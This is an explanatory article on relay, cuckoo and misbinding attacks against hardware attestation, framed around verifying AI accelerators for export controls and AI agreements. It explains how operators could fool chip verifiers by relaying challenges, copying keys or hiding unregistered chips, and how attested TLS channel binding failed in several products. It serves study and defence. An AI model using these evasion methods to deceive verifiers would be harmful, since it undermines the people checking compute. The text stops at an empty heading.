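# Relay and cuckoo attacks on hardware attestation: checking that a report comes from the chip it is credited to

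## What an attestation proves and what it leaves open

Remote attestation is a way of checking a computer from a distance. A security chip in the machine, or a protected part of its processor, signs a statement about what the machine is and what software it has loaded, and somebody elsewhere checks the signature. The party that asks for the statement is the verifier, and the device that should give it is the prover. Companies that rent cloud servers can use attestation before they send private data to a machine whose owner they don't fully trust. Researchers in AI governance would like to use the same kind of signature to check whether AI chips are where their owners declared them to be and are doing what their owners declared.

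A valid signature shows that some genuine chip signed the report, but not that it was the chip the verifier meant to check.

### How a chip comes to sign a report

The signature depends on a pair of mathematically related long numbers called keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone make a signature, so it can be shared freely. At the factory, the maker puts a different private key into each chip and certifies, in a short signed document called a certificate, that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Makers usually keep their most valuable key, the root key, away from the production line. They use it to sign a certificate for a second key, use the second to sign one for a third, and so on down to the chip, forming a certificate chain. A verifier who already holds the root public key can check each certificate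 in the chain and trust a chip it has never dealt with before.

"Measuring" a program means running it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one letter of the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number.

The TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a small security chip on a computer's board that collects such measurements while the machine starts. A first piece of code, which everyone has to trust, measures the next piece, sends the result to the TPM and only then launches it. That piece does the same for its successor. The TPM keeps the running total in a register, by a rule that Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, write roughly like this:

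new value = H(old value | new measurement)

Here H is the hash function and the bar means "joined to". The register starts at zero, so after two pieces of software with measurements m1 and m2 it holds H(H(0 | m1) | m2). Software can add to the register but can't set it to an arbitrary value, so the only way to reach a given final value is to load the same pieces in the same order. If a tampered operating system loads second, m2 changes, as does every later value of the register, and no later step can restore the expected value.

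A signed register value is still of little use on its own, because the owner of a machine could record one good answer and replay it for years. So the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the TPM signs it together with the register values. The verifier then checks that the signature fits the public key, that the certificates lead up to the maker's root, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the register values appear on its list of acceptable software. The nonce proves that the signature was made after the verifier sent it, but not how far the nonce travelled before it reached a chip that could sign it.

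TPMs are designed to hide which TPM is answering. Each has one endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies, but it signs reports with separate attestation keys, and it can have practically any number of those. Either a trusted intermediary certifies the attestation keys, or a cryptographic scheme does so without one. Two verifiers can therefore both be sure that they are dealing with a real TPM but be unable to tell whether it is the same one. This protects privacy but makes it harder to count machines.

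The other limit is that the measurements cover only the loading of software. Asokan and Paverd point out that an attacker who hijacks a correctly loaded program while it runs does not change the measurements. They add that there are so many software packages, and they change so often, that the list of acceptable values is very hard to maintain.

### Protected programs and AI accelerators

A trusted execution environment (TEE) narrows the task. This part of a processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner, and can attest to that program. In Intel's older version, SGX, the attestation covers only the code and configuration inside the protected region, so the list of acceptable values is much shorter. The newer version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out.

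AI work mostly runs on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs). These were outside the protected region until NVIDIA built attestation into its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA has published little about the internals. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its software and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents.

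Their reconstruction follows the same pattern as the TPM, with more layers. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip, where apparently only one small security processor can read it. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Three more certificates sit above those for the attestation and identity keys, ending in NVIDIA's root.

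The verifier gets the lower two certificates in the chain from the GPU and the upper three from the driver, the program the computer uses to control the GPU. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain. It also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been withdrawn. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes this as a real-time check.

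The verifier fetches the report only after that. The report contains a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions, and 64 records, each with the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier uses those versions to download NVIDIA's signed reference values, then compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails.

Even so, a GPU alone is an incomplete TEE, according to Intel's current documentation (2026), because it relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor to handle the data that goes in and out. Intel therefore recommends a composite attestation, in which its client software collects separate evidence from the processor and the GPU. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's service, and both verdicts come back in a single signed token. One request can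 cover up to eight GPUs. As expected, two GPUs of the later Blackwell generation in Intel's sample token have the same nonce and different identity numbers.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose that every one of these checks succeeds for an accelerator that some company has declared to a regulator. It is tempting to read the result as "that accelerator is fine". But a regulator could mean at least five different things by this:

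- The chip is genuine.
- It is this particular chip, the one in the register.
- It is at this place.
- It runs this software.
- It does the work in question.

The quickest way to see which of them an attestation covers is to read the list of a checked report's contents. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* gives 31 entries per GPU in its latest version. Most are the outcomes of the checks above: whether the certificates are valid, whether the signature and the nonce match, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values. The rest include the hardware model, an identity number, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is switched off. No entry gives the GPU's location or the job it is working on.

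An attestation best supports the claim that the chip is genuine. NVIDIA puts this claim first, together with the authenticity of the firmware, when it explains what GPU attestation is for. The claim holds as long as nobody steals the maker's signing keys or extracts the key from a chip.

Each NVIDIA GPU has its own key and identity number, so a regulator that has recorded them can match a report to a particular chip in its register, but the match strictly shows only that the report was signed with that chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that adversaries with physical access could extract the keys from GPUs, which would let another device answer in the chip's name. NVIDIA's security model excludes attacks that involve opening the package and probing the silicon, and Gu and colleagues note that such an attempt would probably destroy the chip.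 That may reassure a cloud customer, but a government that means to cheat on a treaty has laboratories and can ruin a few chips while it learns to extract the keys.

Attestation supports narrow claims about software. The GPU's records cover firmware, driver and configuration, and the processor's evidence covers what the virtual machine loaded. A GPU runs the same firmware whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather, so a regulator learns almost nothing about the work from a perfect match with NVIDIA's reference values.

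A chip could also sign statements about the work it does, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The chip would need meters for clock cycles or other signs of activity, and would sign the readings with its own key. Customers could also run an approved checking program inside a TEE to prove facts about a training run, such as that it left out a certain dataset, without showing anyone the data. An attestation of the software would then also be evidence about the work, at least on that machine. A developer could still report truthfully on some of its devices and leave out the others, which O'Gara and colleagues call selective reporting.

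### Who needs the missing claims

Attestation has these gaps because it was designed for cloud customers, who want to know that their data will go into a protected chip. If the data can go nowhere else, it matters much less which chip that is or where it is located. A regulator has no data to protect but wants to know about the machines themselves, including any that an operator may not want to disclose.

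Export control shows the difference most plainly. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by the Georgetown research centre CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from known cases. But all those chips would be genuine and would pass a test of genuineness in any country, so enforcers could not use the test to find out where they are.

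The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. A committee version from March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The options are inspections, company attestations and signals that reveal a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A "company attestation" is an assurance from a firm, not a signature from a chip. In November 2026 the bill was still one of three candidates for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

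Without waiting for the outcome, NVIDIA announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must run its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said it would apply new American rules on remote access to GPU servers. A chip's location isn't enough to enforce rules of that kind, because the enforcer has to find out who is using the chip.

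The parties to an agreement on AI development would need even more. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how countries such as the United States and China could each check that the other isn't carrying out a forbidden training run. Their approach starts with locating the chips. Each data centre then accounts for what its chips did, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. These records have to be right about both where each chip was and what it did. If a chip is recorded as idle but is training a model somewhere else, the accounting will be wrong even if the signatures are valid.

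### Two sites

In a made-up case with illustrative figures, an operator has declared one data centre, site A, with 10,000 accelerators, and the verifier has a register of each accelerator's public key. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location that times the chips' replies, stands 20 km from site A. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged delay-based schemes like this the most promising way to locate a chip. The operator also has a secret second data centre, site B, 300 km from both site A and the landmark.

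The verifier asks site A for a report from each of its 10,000 registered accelerators. This takes 1,250 requests, because Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request. Every report comes back with valid certificates, the right nonce and approved firmware. If nobody has extracted a key, the verifier can be confident that 10,000 registered chips exist, have power and started up with the expected software. The records for that day must still account for 240,000 chip-hours, which is 10,000 chips over 24 hours.

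An honest operator would produce exactly this result. So would an operator that had moved some of the accelerators to site B and left a computer at site A to forward the challenges and return the answers, which is a relay attack. An operator could also produce it by keeping all 10,000 at site A, switched on and idle, while unregistered accelerators did the training at site B. None of these cases involves forgery. The landmark might expose the relay, because an answer from site B has much further to travel, but it can't reveal that the training is happening elsewhere when the idle chips really are 20 km away.

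## How a genuine attestation comes to vouch for the wrong machine

An operator that leaves a computer at site A to pass challenges on to site B is using a trick much older than attestation. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, a 2017 survey by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces it to the chess grandmaster problem, which the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. A beginner plays two grandmasters by post, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Without needing to understand any of the moves, the beginner either wins one game and loses the other or draws both.

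### Mafia fraud and terrorist fraud

Cryptographers ran into the same problem in the 1980s while designing identity cards. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had found a way for a card to prove that it holds a secret number without revealing the number. In the basic version, an impostor who doesn't know the secret has a one-in-two chance of passing each round of questions, and so about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. Shamir told a journalist that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and the owners still couldn't impersonate him.

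In 1987, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio showed in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* how the owner of a Mafia-run restaurant could impersonate a customer. The customer puts a card into the owner's reader to pay for a meal while the owner's accomplice is buying a diamond at a jeweller's. The jeweller's reader sends a question to the accomplice's fake card, which forwards it by hidden radio to the restaurant, where the owner's reader passes it to the customer's card. The correct answer travels back the same way, and the jeweller's reader identifies the customer as the buyer. More rounds of questions don't help, because the real card answers every one. They called this mafia fraud, after Shamir's remark. The owner and the accomplice collude, while the cardholder and the jeweller are honest and notice nothing.

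In terrorist fraud, the cardholder, who is the prover, colludes with the go-between against the verifier, so the fraud doesn't need a dishonest shopkeeper. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991), in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, imagine a traveller at a border who claims to be somebody else. The real owner of that identity willingly answers the customs officer's questions by radio from elsewhere.

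In terrorist fraud, the prover answers challenges for someone else but keeps the secret key. Desmedt and colleagues also considered a prover who gives the key away, which they compared to renting out a passport. The renter can travel under the owner's name, and the owner gets an alibi for any crime he commits at home in the meantime.

Better cryptography doesn't stop these attacks. In an ordinary man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker alters messages, and a signature can expose the change, but a relay forwards them unaltered. Avoine and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't even have to know what the messages mean. They list working relays against keyless car locks and against Britain's "Chip and PIN" payment cards, which had strong cryptography and also asked for a PIN. According to Bengio and colleagues, making the verifier prove its identity too doesn't help, because the go-betweens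 can forward those messages as well. They cite the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's observation that such a system "is identifying the key rather than the individual".

### Parno's cuckoo attack

The computer scientist Bryan Parno brought the problem to security chips in 2008. In the scenario of Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, Alice wants to know whether she can safely type her secrets into the computer in front of her. She is sure that nobody has tampered with the hardware, but malware may have got in. She has a small device that she trusts, such as a USB fob, to act as the verifier. The attack goes like this:

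1. Alice's device sends a nonce to the computer and asks for its TPM's certificate and a signed report.
2. Malware on the computer intercepts the request and forwards it to a machine that the attacker owns, which has a TPM of its own.
3. The attacker's machine has loaded exactly the approved software, so its TPM signs the nonce together with the right register values.
4. The malware passes the certificate and the report to Alice's device, where every check succeeds.

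Alice now trusts the computer, and the malware copies whatever she types. Encrypting her secrets with the public key in the certificate wouldn't protect them, because that key belongs to the attacker's TPM. The TPM's designers promised protection against software attacks, not against an owner with laboratory tools. Parno named the attack after the cuckoo, which replaces other birds' eggs with its own and leaves those birds to feed its chick.

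To find out which assumption lets the attack through, Parno wrote the situation down in predicate logic, a notation for properties of things and relations between them. The model has seven predicates, in which p stands for a person, c for a computer and t for a TPM:

- TrustedPerson(p): the user trusts p.
- SaysSecure(p, c): p says that c is physically secure.
- PhysSecure(c): c is physically secure.
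- TrustedT(t): the user can trust t.
- TrustedC(c): the user can trust c.
- On(t, c): t is inside c.
- CompSaysOn(c, t): c reports that t is inside it.

Six axioms connect them. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c) | A trusted person can vouch for a computer's physical security. |
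| 2 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t) | Nobody should trust a TPM inside a computer that is not physically secure. |
| 3 | On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t) | A TPM inside a physically secure computer deserves trust. |
| 4 | On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c) | A trusted TPM makes its computer trusted, through attestation. |
| 5 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c) | An untrusted TPM makes its computer untrusted. |
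| 6 | CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c) | If a computer reports that a TPM is inside it, the TPM is inside it. |

Let C be Alice's computer, M the attacker's machine and T the TPM inside M. There are five assumptions. Alice trusts herself, and she says that C is physically secure. T is inside M, and M is not physically secure. The malware makes C report that T is inside C. From these, the axioms give:

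1. PhysSecure(C), by Axiom 1, because Alice vouches for C.
2. On(T, C), by Axiom 6, because C reports it.
3. TrustedT(T), by Axiom 3, from steps 1 and 2.
4. TrustedC(C), by Axiom 4, from steps 2 and 3.
5. ¬TrustedT(T), by Axiom 2, because T is inside M and M is not secure.
6. ¬TrustedC(C), by Axiom 5, from steps 2 and 5.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other about the TPM, and steps 4 and 6 contradict each other about whether Alice's computer is trusted. Alice would never notice because she doesn't know that M exists, so she stops at step 4 and starts typing.

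Step 2 is the false step, because T is not inside C. Parno regards the other axioms as inherent to the problem, since they express what Alice can know about her own hardware, what a TPM can withstand and what attestation is for. Under Axiom 6, however, a computer's report about its own TPM counts as fact, even though the user is trying to find out whether to believe that computer. Parno couldn't delete the axiom, because the user would then have no way to conclude that any TPM is inside any computer. His remedies keep it but replace the computer's report with a direct hardware connection or a trusted person's word.

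### Why cutting the network is not enough

One possible defense is to disconnect the computer from the network. The malware then can't forward a challenge, so it must either fail to answer or let the computer's own TPM reply. In 1991, Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar defense for identity cards, in which the verifier would put the card in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, while the card answered.

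Parno objects that the network doesn't appear anywhere in the axioms or the assumptions, so removing it can't remove the contradiction. There is also a practical way round. The attacker owns the machine M and can open its TPM, take out the private key and give it to the malware in advance, along with the TPM's certificate and a list of approved register values. The malware can then sign reports without contacting anybody. (Parno also considered timing the replies, but the TPMs of the day were too slow for that.)

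The malware needs what Parno calls a "TPM oracle", which is any source of answers that look like a TPM's but come without a TPM's protection. A network link to another machine is one such source, and a stolen key is another. The Faraday cage would fail in the same way if cardholders could copy their secrets onto a second card, so Bengio and colleagues wanted tamper-proof cards whose secrets even their owners didn't know.

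### Signatures that hide the signer

TPMs can sign reports without disclosing which TPM has signed. Parno notes that this allows the cuckoo attack. An intermediary that certifies attestation keys will certify the attacker's as well, because the attacker's TPM is also genuine. Direct anonymous attestation, which needs no intermediary, hides the signer by design, so Alice couldn't use it to notice a substitution even if she had interacted with the right TPM before.

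Anonymity also limits how long a successful check remains valid. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) discusses TEEs that use a new key for each session and certify it with a group signature, which shows only that some member of a group has signed. If a verifier establishes by other means that a key belongs to the device on the table, it has to do so again in the next session, because the device will then have a different key.

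For a regulator, the consequences would be worse than for Alice. If the accelerators at site A signed anonymously, one genuine chip could answer all 10,000 challenges, given enough time, and the verifier could not tell. Most of the chips that matter here don't sign anonymously. NVIDIA's GPUs have lasting identity numbers, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the major processor TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm each expose an identifier unique to the processor.

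This puts the verifier with a register of public keys in a better position than Alice. An unregistered chip can't stand in for a registered one because its key won't match, so the attacker has to use a registered chip or a copy of a registered chip's key. But the register doesn't make Axiom 6 hold unless someone other than the operator has established which chip is in which machine.

### Misbinding

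The cuckoo attack is related to identity misbinding, a wider class of attacks discussed in *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019). In these attacks, a dishonest participant brings honest parties together under a false impression of who is connected to whom.

In the standard example, Alice and Carol agree on a secret key over an open line and sign their messages. Bob sits in between and replaces Alice's name and signature with his own. Alice correctly believes that she shares a key with Carol, but Carol believes that she shares it with Bob. Bob never learns the key, so he can't read anything encrypted with it. But if Carol were a bank and Alice deposited money, Carol would credit it to Bob.

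Designers of internet protocols prevent this by cryptographically protecting the participants' names along with the key, so that both ends must agree on who is taking part. Sethi and colleagues show why the same defence fails when a user pairs two physical devices, such as a phone and a headset over Bluetooth. A compromised headset can relay the pairing messages to a different device. The phone and that other device then connect, and each may have the other's correct name. The user, who never looked at the names, still believes that the phone is connected to the headset on the table. Sethi and colleagues built this attack and ran it against Bluetooth. The user wants to connect to the device within reach, and a name in a message can't show which device that is, so they don't blame a technical slip in the protocol.

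An inspector in front of a server rack has the same difficulty. The inspector can point to a machine, but the signed report contains an identity number, and somebody has to establish that the number belongs to that machine. Adding fields to the report won't establish this if the suspect machine or its owner supplies their contents.

### When the owner is the suspect

In Parno's scenario, Alice owns the computer and is the victim of the attack. She can vouch for the hardware because she has every reason to protect it, and Parno thinks secure general-purpose computing is difficult without somebody in that role. But under an AI agreement or an export rule, the machine's owner may be the one who cheats.

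If an operator whom the verifier doesn't trust takes Alice's place, Axiom 1 no longer establishes PhysSecure(C). Steps 3 and 4 then fail too, and the verifier has no grounds for trusting the machine. Repairing Axiom 6 wouldn't restore those steps, because even a verifier who knew for certain which chip was in which machine would still need evidence that nobody had opened the chip to get its key. So the verifier needs a substitute for Alice's own knowledge of where the chip is and her confidence that it is intact.

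The attack is also easier for an operator, which doesn't need malware because it already decides what runs on its machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), on attestation for virtual machines in data centres, ranks relaying as the primary threat from an adversary who controls the host computer. Where the verifier compares a TEE report with a TPM's, the nonces and software measurements have to agree across two different machines, and a careless relay will usually produce a mismatch. Avoiding a mismatch is hard for malware on a stranger's laptop, but presumably fairly easy for an operator that configures both machines.

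De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give an everyday example in which the device's owner is dishonest. The host of a confidential meeting asks each guest's phone for a protected log showing that the camera and microphone are off. One guest records the meeting and supplies the log of a second phone elsewhere, whose camera and microphone really are off. Connecting the host's verifier to the guest's phone by cable doesn't prevent this, because the guest's phone can still contact the second phone over another channel. If the security chip answered only challenges that arrived through a particular port, a helper could plug a copy of the verifier's equipment into that port on the second phone and repeat the challenge there. The second phone's chip works correctly, but it can't distinguish the repeated challenge from a normal request.

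Much recent work on physical attacks still assumes that the machine's owner is trustworthy. Sakurai proposes that a data centre's operator sign a certificate for each of its processors, so that an attacker can't pass off a machine at home as one in a well-guarded data centre. The threat model excludes attackers who can get at the operator's own machines. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, but an inspector checking that company would learn little from its signature.

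A verifier should expect more determined cheats under some rules than under others. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise ask for methods that work against states determined to conceal violations. Smugglers may have fewer resources, but they aren't necessarily less inventive. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already gone to China.

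### Four ways to cheat with two sites

The operator with a declared site A and a secret site B has several options. In each, the verifier has its register of 10,000 public keys, and every report it receives passes.

| What the operator does | What the verifier wrongly believes | What the verifier would have to tie the report to |
|---|---|---|
| A registered chip at A answers for a machine at B | The machine it is connected to is the one that attested | The connection and the machine |
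| It moves a registered chip to B and leaves a computer at A to forward challenges | The chip is still at A | The place |
| It copies a registered chip's key, leaves the copy at A and uses the chip at B | The chip itself is answering | The physical chip |
| It runs unregistered chips at B, and nobody asks them for a report | The registered chips are all the chips there are | There is no report to tie to anything |

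In the first case, the verifier wants an approved checking program to run on one of the declared machines. It opens a connection to what should be a machine at site A, but the connection ends at site B. The machine there forwards the challenge to a registered chip at A, which has loaded the program and signs a truthful report saying so. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a protocol against relays that present valid evidence from one machine as evidence about another. The landmark can't detect the relay by timing the chip's reply, because the chip that answers really is at site A, 20 km away. The verifier needs proof that the machine at the other end of the connection is the one that produced the report.

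If the operator moves the chip itself to site B and leaves a forwarding computer at site A as a decoy, the identity number, signature and software are all correct, but the location is wrong. This is close to terrorist fraud, because whoever controls the genuine key cooperates and the answers come live from far away. Tee and Happel give this manoeuvre as the reason a location check must also establish which chip is replying. Whether the verifier can detect the extra delay from site B depends on how consistent the chip's and the network's response times are.

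A copied key also defeats the timing check, because the answer now does come from site A. Copying the key is the counterpart of the rented passport and of Parno's malware that works without a network. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the private key the main security problem for chips that report their own location. Whoever holds the key can also sign false software measurements, so the verifier could no longer trust attestation even to show which software is running.

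Copying keys is laborious, though, because every chip has a different one. An operator that wants to move 1,000 chips must extract 1,000 keys. The tools Tee and Happel mention are focused ion beams, which can cut into a chip at microscopic scale, and laser scanning microscopes. If Gu and colleagues are right that probing an H100 would probably destroy it, the operator would be left with a key at site A and no working chip to send to site B. A verifier shouldn't rely on that obstacle, because in 2025 the TEE.fail attack showed that some processors' keys can be extracted through the computer's memory, without opening the processor. To detect a copied key, the verifier has to recognise the chip by something the operator can't copy, such as its manufacturing differences, or send somebody to look at it.

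Binding cannot help in the fourth case, because it connects a report to something and the chips at site B never produce a report. If 5,000 unregistered accelerators run there around the clock, they add 120,000 chip-hours a day, half as many as the whole declared fleet, while the records for site A remain correct. As *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts it, no verification mechanism can "force actual verification of activities". Operators submit to checks because they fear sanctions or a stop to further sales, and somebody who has obtained chips illegally has less to lose by not reporting.

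Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden computing power as a separate task. A verifier has to check that declared work follows the rules, that the known data centres have accounted for all their use, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. As bindings improve, hidden chips will look more attractive to a cheat, because bindings do not rule them out.

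Scher and Thiergart would track the supply of chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Covert data centres may be hard to spot, and advances in distributed training let many smaller sites work together as one. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could in principle follow each chip from the factory. But the register would miss chips that left the factory before it began or that smugglers had already diverted. To find those, Baker and colleagues turn to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. All three could reveal a site whose chips never answer a challenge, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective each would be.

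## Tying the attestation to one connection

One way to cheat with two sites is to route the verifier's encrypted connection, meant for a declared machine at site A, to a machine at site B that gets its attestation from a registered chip at A. The verifier can detect this if the signed report contains a value unique to its own connection, a technique called channel binding. Channel binding is cheap because it needs no new hardware or site visit, but in 2026 researchers showed that several products had implemented it incorrectly, including systems meant to keep AI users' data private.

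### How a TLS connection starts

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that protects the connection between a browser and a bank's website. The side that opens the connection is the client and the other side is the server. Here the verifier is the client, and the machine it wants to check is the server. They begin with a handshake, a short exchange of messages that leaves both sides with keys nobody else knows. In the current version, TLS 1.3, it goes roughly like this:

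1. The client picks a secret number x and sends a value computed from it, g^x, together with a random number.
2. The server picks a secret number y and sends g^y, also with a random number.
3. Each side combines its own secret number with the value it received. Both arrive at g^xy, the shared secret, and start encrypting.
4. The server sends a certificate, which links a name such as a web address to a public key. It signs a hash of the messages so far with the matching private key.
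5. Each side sends a "Finished" message, which confirms that both saw the same handshake. They then derive the keys for the actual data.

Here is the third step with small numbers. Let g be 5, and let every result be replaced by its remainder after dividing by 23. The client picks 6 and sends 8, which is the remainder of 5^6. The server picks 15 and sends 19, the remainder of 5^15. The client raises 19 to the 6th power, the server raises 8 to the 15th, and both get 2, the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 19. In real connections the numbers are so large that nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared secret from the two numbers sent.

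The third step doesn't tell the client whom it shares the secret with, so the server needs a certificate. But a certificate covers only a name. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that it gives no assurance about the server's hardware or software. An attestation covers those but not the connection, so a client can receive a valid certificate and a valid attestation that belong to two different machines.

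### Before, during or after the handshake

A server can add an attestation at three points. It can get the report before the handshake and put it inside the certificate, as in Intel's RA-TLS. It can produce the report during the handshake, in reply to a nonce in the client's first message. Or the two sides can finish an ordinary handshake and then send the nonce and the report through the encrypted connection.

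According to *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026), the first option leaves TLS as it is but changes how authorities issue certificates, and the second needs invasive changes to TLS itself. The third needs neither, but applications that use TLS have to handle the extra messages.

The third option is also slower. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but Together*, tested a cloud server with AMD's TEE, which took 6 milliseconds to generate a report. With a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, attestation during the handshake added about 5% to the connection's set-up time. Attestation after the handshake more than doubled the set-up time at any delay of 10 milliseconds or more. This matters to a busy online service, but would make little difference to a regulator that checks each machine once a day.

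In 2024, Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, still recommended attestation during the handshake, partly for its speed. He has since become its most persistent critic.

### What goes into the signed report

An attestation report usually has a field that the software can fill with data of its choice. On AMD's processors, the chip signs this field without interpreting it. The verifier works out what the field should contain and checks that it matches, so how strongly the report is tied to the connection depends on what the software puts there.

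If the verifier's nonce is the only handshake value in the report, the machine at site B can relay the nonce to the genuine chip at site A, as in the cuckoo attack, and get back a matching report. Any other value sent openly in the handshake has the same weakness, because the machine at site B can read and forward it too.

A better choice is the server's public key. The program in the TEE creates a new key pair, puts the public key in the report and uses the private key for the signature in step 4. The machine at site B can't substitute its own key, because it wouldn't match the report, so it has to obtain the private key. However, the chip's signature shows only that some software gave it this public key. It doesn't show who else has the private key, which a bug may have leaked or somebody outside the TEE may have supplied.

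The prototype by Weinhold and colleagues also includes the shared secret. It hashes g^xy together with the handshake messages, which include the nonce, and the chip signs the result. To read the traffic, a machine in the middle has to run two handshakes, one with the verifier and one with the genuine chip. Suppose it picks 3 and sends 10 in both directions. It then shares the secret 6 with the verifier and the secret 5 with the chip. The chip signs a hash made with 5, but the verifier checks for one made with 6, so the check fails even if the attacker has stolen the server's private key. If the machine instead forwarded the original 8 and 19 unchanged, the check would succeed, but the machine wouldn't have the shared secret and could neither read nor alter the data.

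### What the formal analysis found

Attacks on a protocol with this many messages are easy to overlook, so researchers use programs to search for them. One such program, ProVerif, takes a description of a protocol and of an attacker who can intercept, change and send messages, and tries to prove that a stated property always holds. It usually treats the cryptography as unbreakable, so the attacks it finds exploit flaws in the protocol's logic.

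In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found what they call diversion attacks on RA-TLS and on a draft standard for attestation during the handshake, then under consideration at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In both protocols the attestation replaced the ordinary certificate, so nothing established the server's name. An attacker could redirect the client to any server that ran the same software in a TEE, so one compromised TEE anywhere could endanger every such connection.

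The verifier's register rules out servers with unregistered chips. But if all 10,000 accelerators at site A sit in machines that run the same software, the operator could still divert a connection from one declared machine to another, unless the verifier knows which chip to expect at each address.

A second study assumed that designers had already fixed the diversion problem, and looked for relays that would still work. In it, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, tested whether a report always belongs to the connection on which the client accepts it. With the names of the events simplified, the property is:

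for all ev, x, y: ClientAccepts(ev, x) ∧ ServerProduces(ev, y) → x = y

Here ev is the report, and x and y are now the secrets of the client's and the server's connections. If the client accepts a report on one connection and the server produced it on another, x and y differ and the property fails. In the example with small numbers, x is 6 and y is 5. The researchers defined three versions of the property, one for each secret that TLS derives along the way:

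| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret g^xy | The values g^x and g^y |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | The shared secret and the whole of both sides' first messages |
| 3 | The client's application key, which encrypts the actual data | The shared secret and every message up to the server's "Finished" |

A design that reaches level 3 also reaches levels 1 and 2. The researchers tried seven ways of filling the report's free field: the random number from the client's first message, a separate attestation nonce, a value computed from the client's first message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. None of the seven contains the shared secret. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, who develop one of the affected products, report in *TLS and TEEs* that all seven allowed relays and none reached even level 1.

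How hard the attack is depends on the design. Meta's private AI processing tied the attestation only to the random number in the client's first message, so an attacker would need just a link to a genuine chip. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed that system at length, without formal methods, and missed the problem. Cocos AI, which runs AI computations on several parties' confidential data, and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast both combined a nonce with the public key, so an attacker also has to steal the private key from the TEE. Miladinovic and colleagues maintain that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the TEE, but they accept that it shouldn't depend on that one assumption.

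### Advisories and the withdrawn draft

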